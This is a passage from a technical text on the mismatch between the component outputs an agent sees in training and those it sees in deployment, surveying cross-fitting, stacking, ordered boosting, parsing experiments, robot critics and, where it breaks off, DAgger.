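*Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a search agent that the team had trained. The agent works inside a *harness*, a program that stores the documents the agent finds, tags them by importance, links those that mention the same names or dates, and records which claims the agent has verified. Most of this follows fixed rules, so the harness is only partly a learned component. The team switched off parts of the harness without retraining the agent, and tested it on 100 questions from BrowseComp+, a set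 of difficult research questions.

With everything off, the share of relevant documents in the agent's final selection fell by 12.2%, to 0.513. The share of answer-bearing documents that it selected fell by 6.4%, from 0.667 to 0.624. Removing only the importance tags lowered this second share by 7.9%, more than turning everything off did, which suggests that chance plays a large part. If each question is scored as pass or fail and the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the 4.3-point drop from 0.667 to 0.624 has a standard error of 4.8 points.

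The agent's behaviour changed too. On questions that it solved with the full harness but failed with one part missing, the share of its actions that were searches rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, while it read documents and verified claims between half and one-sixth as often. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had not just lost information. A mismatched policy would produce this pattern, but so might an agent trained without that part of the harness. The comparison also leaves out the questions that the agent still solved with the part missing.

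Another of their results suggests that some of the drop is due to lost information. GPT-5.4, which they did not train for either harness, scored 0.849 for relevant documents with the new harness and 0.807 with an earlier one. The information in the harness therefore helped even a model that had not learned to depend on it.

### Cheaper diagnostics

A full grid requires training several agents, which may be too expensive. Some simpler tests can show whether it is worth the cost.

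The easiest check is to compare the component's accuracy on the agent's training examples with its accuracy on held-out ones. A large gap means the agent learned from unrealistically accurate in-sample outputs. The comparison should be made separately for each kind of report. However, the size of the gap does not predict the size of the mismatch loss. In the factory, that loss appears only below 94%.

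Another test is to give the finished agent the ground truth in place of the component's output, as Zhu and colleagues did with their driving planners. With perfect reports, the trusting factory agent earns 1.00 instead of 0.25, so the classifier's errors clearly reduce its earnings. But this again measures the total loss from the component's errors, not just the part due to mismatch. The result is also ambiguous when earnings don't change. The agent that checks every casting still earns 0.70 with perfect reports because it ignores them.

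It also helps to count how often the agent checks, retries or searches with each component. The trusting agent never checks with either classifier, which shows that it has not adjusted to the weaker one. Similarly, the number of searches made by the agents in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* depended on the training corpus and hardly at all on the test corpus. The Search-R1 agent trained on the complete copy of Wikipedia averaged 1.72 searches with that copy and 1.74 with the incomplete one. The agent trained on the incomplete copy averaged 2.23 searches with the complete copy and 2.31 with the incomplete one.

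More searching is not always better. With IGPO, the agent trained on the complete copy searched more (about 3.0 times, compared with 1.7). Medians are also useful alongside averages. In *AgentPerturb*, successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more text on average when inputs were altered, but a few very long runs caused the increase and the median barely changed.

If the agent does not adjust, a team can impose a more cautious rule on it and test it again. Forcing the trusting agent to check every casting raises its return with the 85% classifier from 0.25 to 0.70. If matched training would find a policy at least as good as the imposed rule, this gain is a lower bound on the mismatch loss. Measuring the gain requires no training.

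## How does cross-fitting give the agent realistic inputs?

A component can be weaker in deployment than in training even if nobody has replaced it. This happens if the factory trains its classifier and its agent on the same 10,000 castings, and the classifier labels 98% of those correctly but only 85% of new ones. The agent learns to trust every report, and its return drops from 0.90 to 0.25 on its first day in use.

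As before, 0.45 of this drop is mismatch loss. The other 0.20 was never achievable in deployment, because the classifier is 98% accurate only on castings whose condition the factory already knows. *Cross-fitting* aims to avoid the mismatch loss by training several copies of the component on different parts of the data. The agent can then learn from each example using the output of a copy that wasn't trained on that example.

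### Why in-sample outputs are too accurate and too confident

Training changes a classifier until its reports match the labels of its training castings. The classifier learns general features, such as what a crack looks like, but also accidental ones, such as a scratch on one cracked casting, which help only with that casting. An in-sample report therefore contains information about the casting's condition that came from the label rather than the X-ray, and a report on a new casting cannot contain such information.

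*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Programs that learn from tables often replace a category, such as a part's supplier, with the average label of the training examples in that category. Suppose the task is to predict whether a casting is cracked, and the category is a serial number unique to each casting. The average is then just the casting's own label, moved towards a default value. A second model that receives this number can classify every training casting correctly. New castings all get the default value, so if half of them are cracked, the model is right half the time.

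This can happen even if the component's weights never change. TabPFN is a neural network that takes labelled table rows as input and predicts the labels of other rows without further training. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, used it to predict which of 200 simulated people had received a treatment. They measured the chance that it ranked a random treated person above a random untreated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. TabPFN scored 0.95 to 0.97 on people whose labels were in its input and 0.70 to 0.72 on others, though the problem diminished rapidly with larger samples. A language model that works from examples in its prompt could have the same problem if the agent trains on those examples.

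In-sample outputs also tend to be too confident. Suppose the classifier gives a probability with each report. Once it classifies all its training castings correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising these probabilities towards 100%. The agent then learns that a report with 99% confidence is almost always right. On new castings, such reports might be right only 88% of the time, which is below the 94% needed to make trusting them worthwhile.

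In a second set of simulations by Weckstein and colleagues, with 1,000 people and many more variables, TabPFN separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly, although the treatment was only weakly predictable. Its in-sample probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, and their root-mean-square error against the true probabilities was 0.377, compared with 0.076 to 0.141 for the other methods. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) attributes similar overconfidence to in-sample *residuals*, the differences between a model's predictions and the true values. Residuals are too small on the model's own training data, so a second model that learns from them underestimates the uncertainty.

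### The procedure

With five folds, the factory would proceed as follows:

1. Split the 10,000 castings at random into five folds of 2,000.
2. Train five copies of the classifier, each on the 8,000 castings outside one of the folds.
3. Use each copy to classify the 2,000 castings it did not train on. Every casting now has one out-of-fold report.
4. Train the agent on these 10,000 reports, using the true labels to calculate its rewards.
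5. Train a final classifier on all 10,000 castings, and deploy it with the agent.

In deployment, every casting is new to the final classifier, so its reports should resemble the out-of-fold ones. Both the agent and the classifier have still learned from all 10,000 training castings.

Each copy must also exclude its held-out fold from any other step that uses labels, such as choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), which describes a system for identifying the language model that wrote an answer, estimates even its feature transformations from the training folds alone. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is less strict. It calculates prompt features from the whole collection but withholds the held-out outcomes from the model. This leaks no labels, although the features may fit the known prompts slightly better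 than new ones.

Step 3 is harder for a search agent because nobody knows in advance what queries the agent will write, so the team has to keep all five retriever copies running while it trains. If a question belongs to the third fold, every query the agent writes for it goes to the copy trained without that fold. Retrievers that compare learned embeddings also need a separate document index for each copy.

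A single held-out split is simpler than cross-fitting. The factory trains the classifier on 5,000 castings and the agent on the classifier's reports about the other 5,000. The factory can then deploy the same classifier that the agent trained with, but each model learns from only half the data.

However, the split doesn't have to be even. The factory agent only has to learn whether to trust reports, and 1,000 held-out reports are enough to measure an accuracy of 85% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The other 9,000 castings can train the classifier. Cross-fitting is more useful when the agent also needs a lot of data, for example to learn how to write queries.

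### From stacked generalization to ordered boosting

Leaving out parts of the data in turn is an older practice than building machine learning pipelines. The *jackknife*, which dates from 1949, recalculates a statistic with each observation left out in turn, and researchers on sentence parsing still call cross-fitting "jackknifing". *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) used left-out examples to train a second model, which was meant to combine several prediction methods or correct the errors of one.

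Wolpert's procedure trains each method on all examples but one and records its guess for the one left out. The guesses and the correct answer become a training example for the second model. After repeating this for every example, the procedure retrains the original methods on all the data and feeds their guesses about new questions to the second model. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2023), in *pystacked*, explain that the guesses have to be out-of-fold because the second model would otherwise give more weight to methods that overfit.

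Cohen and Carvalho (2005), in *Stacked Sequential Learning*, arrived at the same method because of a mismatch between training and testing. One of their models looked for signature lines in 617 email messages, classifying each line using the label of the line before it. In training it received the true label, and since a signature line was always followed by more signature lines, it learned to rely heavily on that label. In testing it had only its own prediction, so after one false alarm it often marked the rest of the message as a signature.

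The model that used the previous line's label had an error rate of 31.8%, compared with 3.5% for a model that ignored the previous line. To test their explanation, Cohen and Carvalho randomly swapped some training lines, which made the previous label less reliable in training. The first model's error rate fell to 2.2%.

They then replaced the true labels with out-of-fold predictions from a separate first model, which lowered the error rate on eight of nine tasks compared with using no neighbouring labels. The second model received a confidence score with each prediction and could learn how much to rely on that score. Because it read the first model's predictions and not its own, one false alarm could no longer cause others further down the page.

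*CatBoost*, a software library for *gradient boosting*, applies a related idea inside a single model. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, so the model is a long pipeline in which every stage trains on the same data. Prokhorenkova and colleagues define a *prediction shift* as the difference between the distributions of a model's predictions on training examples and on test examples with the same features.

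They calculate its effect in a small case. Let the true value be c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model consist of two trees, one for each variable. If each tree gets its own sample of n examples, the model is correct on average, apart from a tiny term. If both trees use the same sample, the effect of x₂ comes out as

c₂ (1 − 1/(n − 1))

With 101 examples, that is 1% too small. The first tree has partly fitted the values of its own training examples, so the errors left for the second tree are too small. This bias shrinks as the dataset grows, which suggests that cross-fitting matters most for small datasets and for components that memorise a lot.

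CatBoost's remedy, *ordered boosting*, shuffles the examples and predicts each one with a model trained only on those before it. Doing this in full would require one model per example, so CatBoost keeps only models trained on the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With 10,000 castings, the one in position 5,000 gets its prediction from the model trained on the first 4,096. Examples near the start get unreliable predictions, so CatBoost uses several random orders.

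The same paper shows that leaving out a single example can still reveal its label. Suppose 50 of 100 castings are cracked, and a very simple component reports the share of cracked castings in its training data. This share is 49/99 when a cracked casting is left out and 50/99 when a sound one is, so a second model can tell them apart perfectly. With five folds of 20, the leak is weaker but remains, because a fold with 12 cracked castings gets 38/80 and one with 8 gets 42/80. Putting the same number of cracked castings in each fold removes the leak in this example.

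### The same split in causal estimation

The name "cross-fitting" is best known from econometrics, where it serves another purpose. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, want to estimate a single number, such as the effect θ of a treatment D on an outcome Y. In their main example,

Y = Dθ + g(X) + U

where X stands for other characteristics that affect the outcome and U is random noise. A machine-learning model estimates the unknown function g. If it trains on the same observations that they use to estimate θ, its errors will be related to the noise in those observations, and this biases the estimate.

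Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model whose output for each of N observations lies a fraction 1/N^(1/2 − ε) of the way from the true value to the observed outcome, where ε is a small positive number. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is only 2.5%. Yet the bias grows relative to the random error of the estimate, in proportion to N^ε, as more data is collected. To remove the bias, they fit the model on one half of the data and estimate θ on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

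The analyst can discard the models once the estimate is ready, so the accuracy of the copies does not have to match that of a later, deployed model. For an agent, that match is the purpose of cross-fitting, so results from econometrics are only indirect evidence about agents. Those results also depend on a formula for θ that is insensitive to small errors in the fitted models. In the simulations of *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), cross-fitting without such a formula brought relatively little benefit.

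### Folds for episodes, prompts and time series

Random folds work only if the examples are independent. Suppose the factory takes three X-rays of each casting. If it assigned images to folds individually, a copy could train on two images of a casting and then classify the third, and its report would again be too accurate. All images of a casting must therefore go into the same fold.

For agents, the natural unit for splitting the data is often the *episode*, a complete attempt at a task. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot on its own successful and failed attempts. A separate model, the critic, estimates how promising each situation is, and these estimates determine which stretches of movement the robot should prefer. A critic trained on an episode might have memorized how it ended, so each critic scores only episodes that were not used in its training, its preprocessing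 or the choice of its settings.

When different copies of the critic score different episodes, one copy may give higher estimates than another, which would favour the episodes it scores. To address this, Zhao and colleagues judge each stretch of movement by how much the critic's estimate changes from start to end, using the same copy for both estimates. If that copy adds a constant amount to every estimate, the amount cancels out for all stretches except those at the very end of an episode.

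With language models, several answers may come from one prompt, and several prompts may have the same intent. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) cross-fits a correction to the signal that a teacher model gives a student model, and keeps all answers to a prompt in one fold. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* holds out whole groups of prompts that share an intent. The R package *crossfit* (2026) supports both grouped and time-based folds.

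Time series also need gaps between the folds. *DeCo* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic forecasting system that predicts the flow and speed of vehicles at road sensors, and the share of time each sensor is occupied. A separate forecaster for each variable reads one hour of measurements, taken every five minutes, and predicts the next hour. A second model then reads the recent measurements and forecasts of all three variables at a sensor and corrects each forecast. This second model takes no actions, so it is not an agent, but it has the same problem with in-sample inputs. If it were trained on in-sample forecasts, it would learn to correct errors smaller than the errors in deployment.

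Yin and colleagues divide the training period into 12 continuous blocks, each about three days long in one of their four datasets, instead of assigning examples to folds at random. Each training example is a two-hour window, and a new one starts every five minutes, so neighbouring windows share 11 of the 12 values to be predicted. With random folds, almost every held-out window would have close neighbours in the training data.

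The forecaster for each block is trained without any window that overlaps the times whose values it has to predict. If overlap with either a window's inputs or its targets counts, this removes 11 windows before the block and 23 after it, which is less than half a percent of the training data. The same separation applies to routine steps. For example, the program does not fill missing measurements in a fold's training data with values from the held-out target times.

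Cross-fitting still differs from deployment in that the forecaster for an early block trains partly on later blocks, while a deployed forecaster has only past data. If traffic patterns drift, the out-of-fold forecasts may be more accurate than deployed ones. A stricter design would train each forecaster only on earlier blocks, much like CatBoost's ordering, but the forecasters for the first blocks would then have little or no training data.

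### What still differs in deployment

Each copy trains on less data than the final component, so it is usually a little weaker. The table shows how much this might matter for the factory classifier, assuming that errors fall with the square root of the dataset's size and that training time is proportional to the amount of data.

| Folds | Data for each copy | Accuracy of the copies | Accuracy of the final classifier | Total training, in full runs |
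|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78.8% | 85% | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 83.2% | 85% | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 84.2% | 85% | 10 |

In the factory the difference is harmless, because checking every casting is the best policy at all these accuracies. It matters when the copies fall below the accuracy at which trusting the reports becomes the better policy and the final classifier falls above it. If the copies were 93% accurate and the final classifier 95%, the agent would err on the side of caution by learning to check, and would earn 0.70 when trusting the reports would earn 0.75.

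More folds bring the copies closer to the final component, but they also mean more copies to train. With a fixed budget, each copy then gets less training, which can make the copies weaker again. In *PAVE*, five folds did no better than two. For a large language model, training even two or three extra copies may take too much compute.

*DeCo* avoids the final refit by deploying all 12 copies of each forecaster. The second model corrects each copy's forecasts, and the system averages the results, so the second model keeps working with the copies it trained on. A forecast for a whole road network takes 61 milliseconds, but running 12 retrievers or detectors at once would often be too slow or expensive.

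Yin and colleagues also tried keeping only four of the 12 copies, so the second model trained on about a third of the windows. The average error stayed within 1.1% of the full system's, and training took less than half as long. This time saving probably depends on the second model being small, at 0.11 million parameters.

The results also depend on how the data are randomly split into folds. Zivich and Breskin (2020), in *Machine learning for causal inference*, ran a medical simulation in which estimates from different random splits of one dataset varied notably. They therefore took the median over 100 splits, which required fitting 600 models for a single estimate, more than most teams could fit if each model were a retriever.

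Cross-fitting has another problem if the component passes the agent *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent an input inside a neural network. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. If a retriever rotated all its query and document embeddings in the same way, their similarities would not change and it would return the same passages. Copies trained separately can therefore use different coordinate systems. An agent that reads the numbers directly would receive embeddings in five coordinate systems during training and a sixth in deployment.

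Cross-fitting is safer when outputs mean the same thing for every copy, as class labels, boxes or passages of text do. The second stage of *DeCo* receives forecasts in ordinary units, and the second stage of *One Sequence Is Enough* receives a score for each possible source model. Scores can still differ in scale between copies. Starting all copies from the same pretrained model may keep their embeddings more similar but does not guarantee that they match.

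Pretraining can also make the split ineffective. If a retriever's base model has trained on the agent's questions and their answers, all copies of the retriever share that knowledge, and holding out a fold during later training does not remove it.

### Which causes of mismatch it can remove

Cross-fitting is the direct remedy when a team has fitted the component on the agent's training examples. It can also help an agent that would otherwise train on ground truth, as the email experiment shows, because it supplies component outputs for labelled data. If the component was trained on different data, the team can run it on the agent's examples without folds.

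Cross-fitting does not help if someone later substitutes a weaker component, because the copies approximate the original one. A team that already knows which component it will deploy can cross-fit that one instead.

Cross-fitting also doesn't prepare the agent for new kinds of input, because all the folds come from the same data. If the factory buys a different X-ray machine, even the classifier's out-of-fold accuracy will probably be higher than its accuracy on the new machine's images. With data from several machines, the factory could hold out one machine at a time. The agent would then learn how reliable the classifier is on an unfamiliar machine, provided that the next machine differs from the others about as much as they differ from each other.

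Finally, an agent's own actions can lead to inputs that the component handles badly. A fixed table of out-of-fold reports covers only the situations already in the data. Sending a search agent's live queries to the out-of-fold retriever copy exposes the agent to the results of its own queries, but does not make the retriever better at answering them.

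## Does cross-fitting work in practice?

The clearest test of cross-fitting comes from sentence parsing. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Older parsers relied heavily on part-of-speech tags like "noun" and "verb". They trained on *treebanks*, collections of sentences that people had annotated by hand with correct ("gold") tags and links, but in use they received tags predicted by a separate model, the tagger.

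By 2017, many parsing researchers cross-fitted their taggers out of habit. In *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, Agić and Schluter (2017) found 70 papers that used cross-fitting. About 80% of these used ten folds, in at least one case just to follow tradition. Agić and Schluter then tested whether cross-fitting helped.

### Parsers for 26 languages

Agić and Schluter used two taggers for each language. The good one was trained on hand-tagged text and was right about 94% of the time. The poor one was right about 72% of the time. It came from a method that copies tags across translations from other languages, designed for languages with little or no tagged text.

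All the parsers trained on the same sentences, but the tags came from different sources. One source was ordinary cross-fitting with 2 to 20 folds. Another was a "linear" variant, in which each copy of the tagger can train on a much smaller share of the data. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser linked to the right word, averaged over the 26 languages.

| Tags in training | Tested with the good tagger | Tested with the poor tagger |
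|---|---|---|
| Gold | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Cross-fitted, ordinary folds | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| Cross-fitted, linear variant | 80.8 | 68.6 |
| Poor tagger's own output | 76.2 | 75.4 |

With the good tagger, cross-fitting beat gold tags by 1.1 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.1 points in Arabic to 3.9 in Danish. These figures use the best number of folds for each language, which slightly overstates the gain. With ten folds for every language, the average gain was still 0.9 points.

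With the poor tagger, ordinary cross-fitting scored 4.1 points higher than training on gold tags but 10.7 points lower than matched training. Matched training needed no folds here because the poor tagger had not been trained on the treebank.

The main parser in these tests scores whole trees. Agić and Schluter repeated the experiment with a *transition-based* parser, which builds the tree through a sequence of actions, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. It scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on average, but the comparison had the same result. This parser is closer to an agent, although it can't do anything like a manual check or a second search. If the tags are unreliable, it can only rely more on the words themselves.

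### How much of the drop was mismatch?

The gold-trained parser's score fell by 19.1 points when the poor tagger replaced the good one. With the poor tagger, the parser with matched training scored 75.4 and the gold-trained parser scored 60.6, so mismatch caused 14.8 points of the drop and information loss caused the other 4.3.

This split slightly understates the information loss, because gold tags don't match the good tagger's output either. The parser trained with ten folds, which is a better starting point, scored 80.6 with the good tagger and 64.0 with the poor one. Of that 16.6-point drop, 5.2 points were information loss and 11.4 were mismatch loss. Cross-fitting removed the small mismatch between gold tags and the good tagger's output, but most of the large mismatch with the poor tagger remained.

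The results differ greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. In English, the gold-trained parser's score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 with the poor tagger, and matched training brought the score with that tagger back to 80.9. In Persian, the gold-trained parser fell from 82.3 to 25.8, and matched training recovered 46.1 of the 56.5 points lost.

### Why ordinary folds cannot imitate a much worse tagger

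Each copy of the tagger trains on at least half of the data, because cross-fitting needs at least two folds. Taggers need little data to become fairly accurate, so the copies were between 92% and 95% accurate whatever the number of folds.

The linear variant removes this limit. Each copy trains on a random share p of the sentences and then tags sentences outside that share. With p at 5% and a treebank of 10,000 sentences, each copy trains on 500 and can tag up to 9,500, so two copies are enough to tag the whole treebank. Their accuracy is about 86%. Agić and Schluter tried no share lower than 5%, and with the poor tagger it worked best for 25 of the 26 languages.

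The parser trained this way still scored 6.8 points lower than the one with matched training. Some of that gap must come from the error rate, since 86% accuracy is well above 72%, but the rest may come from the kind of error. A tagger that has seen only 500 sentences probably goes wrong mostly on unfamiliar words. A tagger built from translations may also mislabel certain common words in the same way every time, and a parser trained on its output can learn what those wrong tags mean. Training taggers on even fewer sentences, until their accuracy fell to 72%, would separate the two explanations. Any remaining gap would be due to the kind of error.

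With the good tagger, reducing p from 95% to 5% lowered the score by only about 0.7 points, so training tags that were somewhat too noisy did little harm. Agić and Schluter recommend estimating how accurate the tags will be in use and choosing p so that the training tags match that accuracy. A smaller treebank needs a larger p, because a tagger trained on 5% of a small treebank is very weak.

Noisy training tags did not always help. To parse languages without a treebank, Agić and Schluter trained parsers on the tags, but not the words, of other languages, and tested them on tags from the new language's poor tagger. Parsers trained on several languages scored 49.4 with gold training tags and 48.3 with tags from poor taggers. Those trained on the single best language scored 52.3 and 52.2. With the transition-based parser, the advantage of gold tags was larger, at 2.1 and 0.7 points. One likely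 reason is that poor taggers for different languages make different mistakes, so the training tags were less accurate but no closer to the test tags.

Earlier results were also mixed. Agić and Schluter cite work by Che and colleagues (2012) on Chinese, in which cross-fitted tags helped one parser and hurt another.

### What became of the tags

Later parsers largely avoided the problem because they no longer needed a tagger. In *Is POS Tagging Necessary or Even Helpful for Neural Dependency Parsing?*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained neural parsers with different combinations of inputs, including tags cross-fitted with five folds. Their score counts a link as correct only if its grammatical label is also right. On English development data, a parser given only whole words scored 93.4. Adding tags raised this to 93.9, adding the characters of each word instead raised it to 94.0, and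 adding both raised it to 93.9.

On one English and two Chinese test sets, the parser with words, characters and cross-fitted tags scored 0.02 to 0.12 points lower than the one with only words and characters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that characters provide much of the same information as tags, for example through word endings, and that tagging errors make the tags less useful. Cross-fitting can let a parser learn how reliable its tags are, but it cannot make them useful when the parser has a better source of the same information. Training the tagger and parser together still raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

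A recent example is *CAIT* (Padovani, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for analysing conversations between children and adults. Its parser, the best of those the team tested, processes the text with a pretrained language model and takes no tags as input. The toolkit includes a separate tagger only for researchers who want tags.

An agent can do without a component only if it can process the raw input itself. A driving planner might learn to work directly from camera images, but a search agent cannot read millions of documents for every question.

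### Robots that learn from a critic's labels

Recent experiments with agents give less clear results. One of them, *PAVE* by Zhao and colleagues, uses a critic to score a robot's recorded movements. For each task, it labels the highest-scoring 30% "positive" and the rest "negative". The robot's policy trains on all the movements with their labels, and in deployment it is always told to act as in the positive examples.

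The team compared in-sample and cross-fitted scores on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin, which vary conditions such as lighting and background. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

| How the critic was trained | Training updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, in-sample scores | 8,000 | 84.8% | 43.4% |
| Two folds | 8,000 | 87.0% | 45.2% |
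| Five folds | 8,000 | 84.7% | 43.3% |
| Two folds, same total training as one critic | 4,000 | 84.1% | 42.7% |

On LIBERO-Plus, cross-fitting with two folds beat in-sample scoring by 2.2 points. Given the spread between runs, the gain is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the other two rows make it doubtful that the gain came from holding out episodes.

The whole gain disappeared with five folds, even though they also keep each episode out of the training data of the critic that scores it. Poor critic accuracy was not the cause. On held-out episodes, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual returns) was 0.039 for the in-sample critic, 0.025 with two folds and 0.024 with five.

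The gain also disappeared when the two critics together received 8,000 updates, the same number as the single critic. In the successful version they received 16,000 in total, so extra training may explain part of the improvement. The comparisons did not include a single critic with 16,000 updates, which would have tested this.

Another possible explanation is that the rest of the system suited the two-fold scores, which would put every alternative at a disadvantage. Two folds was the default setting, and most other departures from the defaults lowered success by a similar amount. For instance, labelling the top 20% as positive gave 84.2% on LIBERO-Plus, and labelling the top 40% gave 84.5%.

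PAVE also differs from the factory because its robot never receives the critic's scores, while the factory's agent continues to receive the classifier's reports in deployment. In-sample scores can therefore harm the robot only by mislabeling its training data. As in econometrics, the copies do not have to resemble a deployed model. In-sample scores also did less harm than flipping 10% of the labels at random, which lowered success on LIBERO-Plus to 83.8%.

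Cross-fitting made even less difference in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The method trains a robot from a few of its own demonstrations and many by a robot with a different body. During training, a weight between 0 and 1 determines how much the method relies on the other robot's data. To calculate this weight, the method normally checks the accuracy of its estimates on the same data it used to make them, so it may favour estimates that only look accurate.

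Chu and colleagues therefore cross-fitted the two, using one half of the data for the estimates and the other for the weight, and vice versa. On three simulated robots, this improved performance somewhat early in training, for example with a one-legged hopper, but made only a mild difference to final performance. There was perhaps little to gain, because a single weight can memorise far less than a classifier or a critic can. As in PAVE, the cross-fitted quantity is not used after training.

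### A judge that the robot still consults

*Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cross-fitting for part of the training of the judge, a component that stays in use after training. The judge is a small network added to a fast model that controls a robot, and it estimates the probability that the current attempt will succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a slower and more capable agent based on GPT-6 Astra takes over until the estimate recovers.

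The judge learns from recorded attempts that each ended in success or failure. One could use the final outcome as the target for every moment of an attempt, but that makes for noisy targets, since an attempt can go well for a long time and then fail. *Temporal-difference learning* also uses the judge's estimates from later in the same attempt. If m decisions are still to come, with estimates q₁ to qₘ, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the target is

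(1 − λ)(q₁ + λq₂ + … + λᵐ⁻¹qₘ) + λᵐY

Li and colleagues set λ to 0.8. With three decisions remaining, the estimates have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the outcome has a weight of 0.512.

These estimates are in-sample, so they tend to be too confident, and they then become targets for the judge's further training. Li and colleagues therefore trained two preliminary judges, each on one half of the recorded scenes, and took out-of-fold estimates from them. They then trained the final judge on all the scenes with the resulting targets.

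They compared the three kinds of target on 5,000 new attempts. Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate.

| Targets for the judge | Calibration error | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 6.8% | 36.2% |
| With the judge's own later estimates | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| With cross-fitted later estimates | 3.1% | 13.8% |

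Using its own estimates helped the judge detect failures but made its probabilities less accurate, which is consistent with the judge reinforcing its own overconfidence. Cross-fitting improved both failure detection and the accuracy of the probabilities. As in PAVE, cross-fitting required extra training, here of two preliminary judges, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Cross-fitting made the judge more accurate. The pipeline also needs a decision rule fitted to the outputs that the judge will produce in deployment. Here the rule is just a threshold, and Li and colleagues chose it using separate scenes that the judge had not trained on.

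The full system's success rate on the RoboTwin tasks rose from 39.8% to 74.5% when the stronger agent handled 30% of the robot's short action sequences. But the comparison of targets measures the judge's accuracy, not the robot's success, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from cross-fitting.

None of these three robot experiments tests the factory's situation. Doing so would require training one agent on in-sample outputs and another on out-of-fold outputs, then deploying both with the same component.

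### When the final component is not one of the copies

*An Error Budget for Shuffled Multimodal Windows in the 3rd WEAR Challenge* (Kooklan, 2026) describes an exercise-recognition system built for a competition. It comes closer in one respect, because its later stages go on receiving the outputs they learned from, but it only makes predictions and takes no actions. The system uses one-second pieces of video and motion-sensor data to identify which of 18 exercises, if any, a person is doing. Several first-stage models classify each piece, and two further stages combine and correct their outputs.

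Kooklan divided the 22 people in the training data into five folds and trained the later stages on out-of-fold outputs, which came from models trained on 17 or 18 people each. For the four new people in the test, Kooklan either refitted a first-stage model on all 22 people or averaged its five copies from the folds. The later stages therefore received outputs from slightly different models than in training.

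The first-stage models were less confident in the test. The highest probability in their combined output averaged 0.636 on out-of-fold data and 0.596 on the new people. The average highest probability from one video model fell from 0.635 to 0.524, while that from a motion-sensor model refitted on everyone hardly changed (0.720 and 0.710).

As Kooklan points out, this comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the models from the effect of changing the people. The four new people may have been harder to classify. Averaging can also lower confidence, because copies that disagree produce a less certain average. Running a single copy, the averaged copies and the refitted model on the same new people could help separate these explanations. Comparing the models' confidence would not require the correct labels.

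The last stage's average confidence in the test was about 0.975, roughly the same as before. It may have handled the less certain inputs well, or it may have become overconfident. The overall score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.938 in cross-validation and 0.923 on the hidden part of the test. A mismatch could have contributed to that gap, but scores for individual people in the training data ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, so a test with four people can easily differ by this much without one.

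Another experiment in the paper suggests that a small difference between the copies and the final model does little harm. Kooklan ran it to check for a subtle leak in the validation. The later stages never train on the people held out for validation, but some of the first-stage models that produce their training data are trained on those people. In a simplified two-stage system, Kooklan closed this leak by also excluding those people from the first-stage models' training data. As a result, the second stage learned from the outputs of models trained on three folds and was tested on the outputs of models trained on four.

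The system scored 0.741, against 0.740 for the original procedure, although both changes would be expected to lower the score, since the leak was gone and the training outputs no longer matched the test outputs. After a final step that labels all of a person's data together, it scored 0.816 against 0.805. Going from three folds to four gives the first-stage models a third more data, while refitting on all five folds after training on four adds only a quarter.

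## What does training the agent and the component together achieve?

Cross-fitting gives the agent realistic component outputs for inputs already in the data, but it does not improve the component on the new inputs the agent produces after it changes.

Suppose the factory's second X-ray has to come from an unusual angle, and the team assumes that the 85% classifier is just as accurate on angled images. The agent then learns to trust two matching reports and to check the casting when the reports differ, which should earn 0.71 per casting. If the classifier is right on only 70% of angled images, two matching reports are right 93% of the time, just short of the 94% needed to justify trusting them. The policy then earns 0.57, less than the 0.70 from checking every casting.

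Training the agent on real reports about angled images would bring it back to 0.70. If training the classifier on the angled images that the agent requests raised its accuracy on them to 95%, the agent's policy would earn 0.81. *Co-training* (here, training the agent and the component jointly or in turn, not the semi-supervised method of the same name) can therefore make the component more informative as well as reduce mismatch.

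### DAgger: collecting data with the current agent

The standard way to deal with shifts caused by an agent's own actions comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. An agent trained only on the expert's runs has never seen the situations that its own mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that an agent that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps when it acts on its own. If ε is 1% and T is 100, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

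Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy the expert's actions.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on everything.
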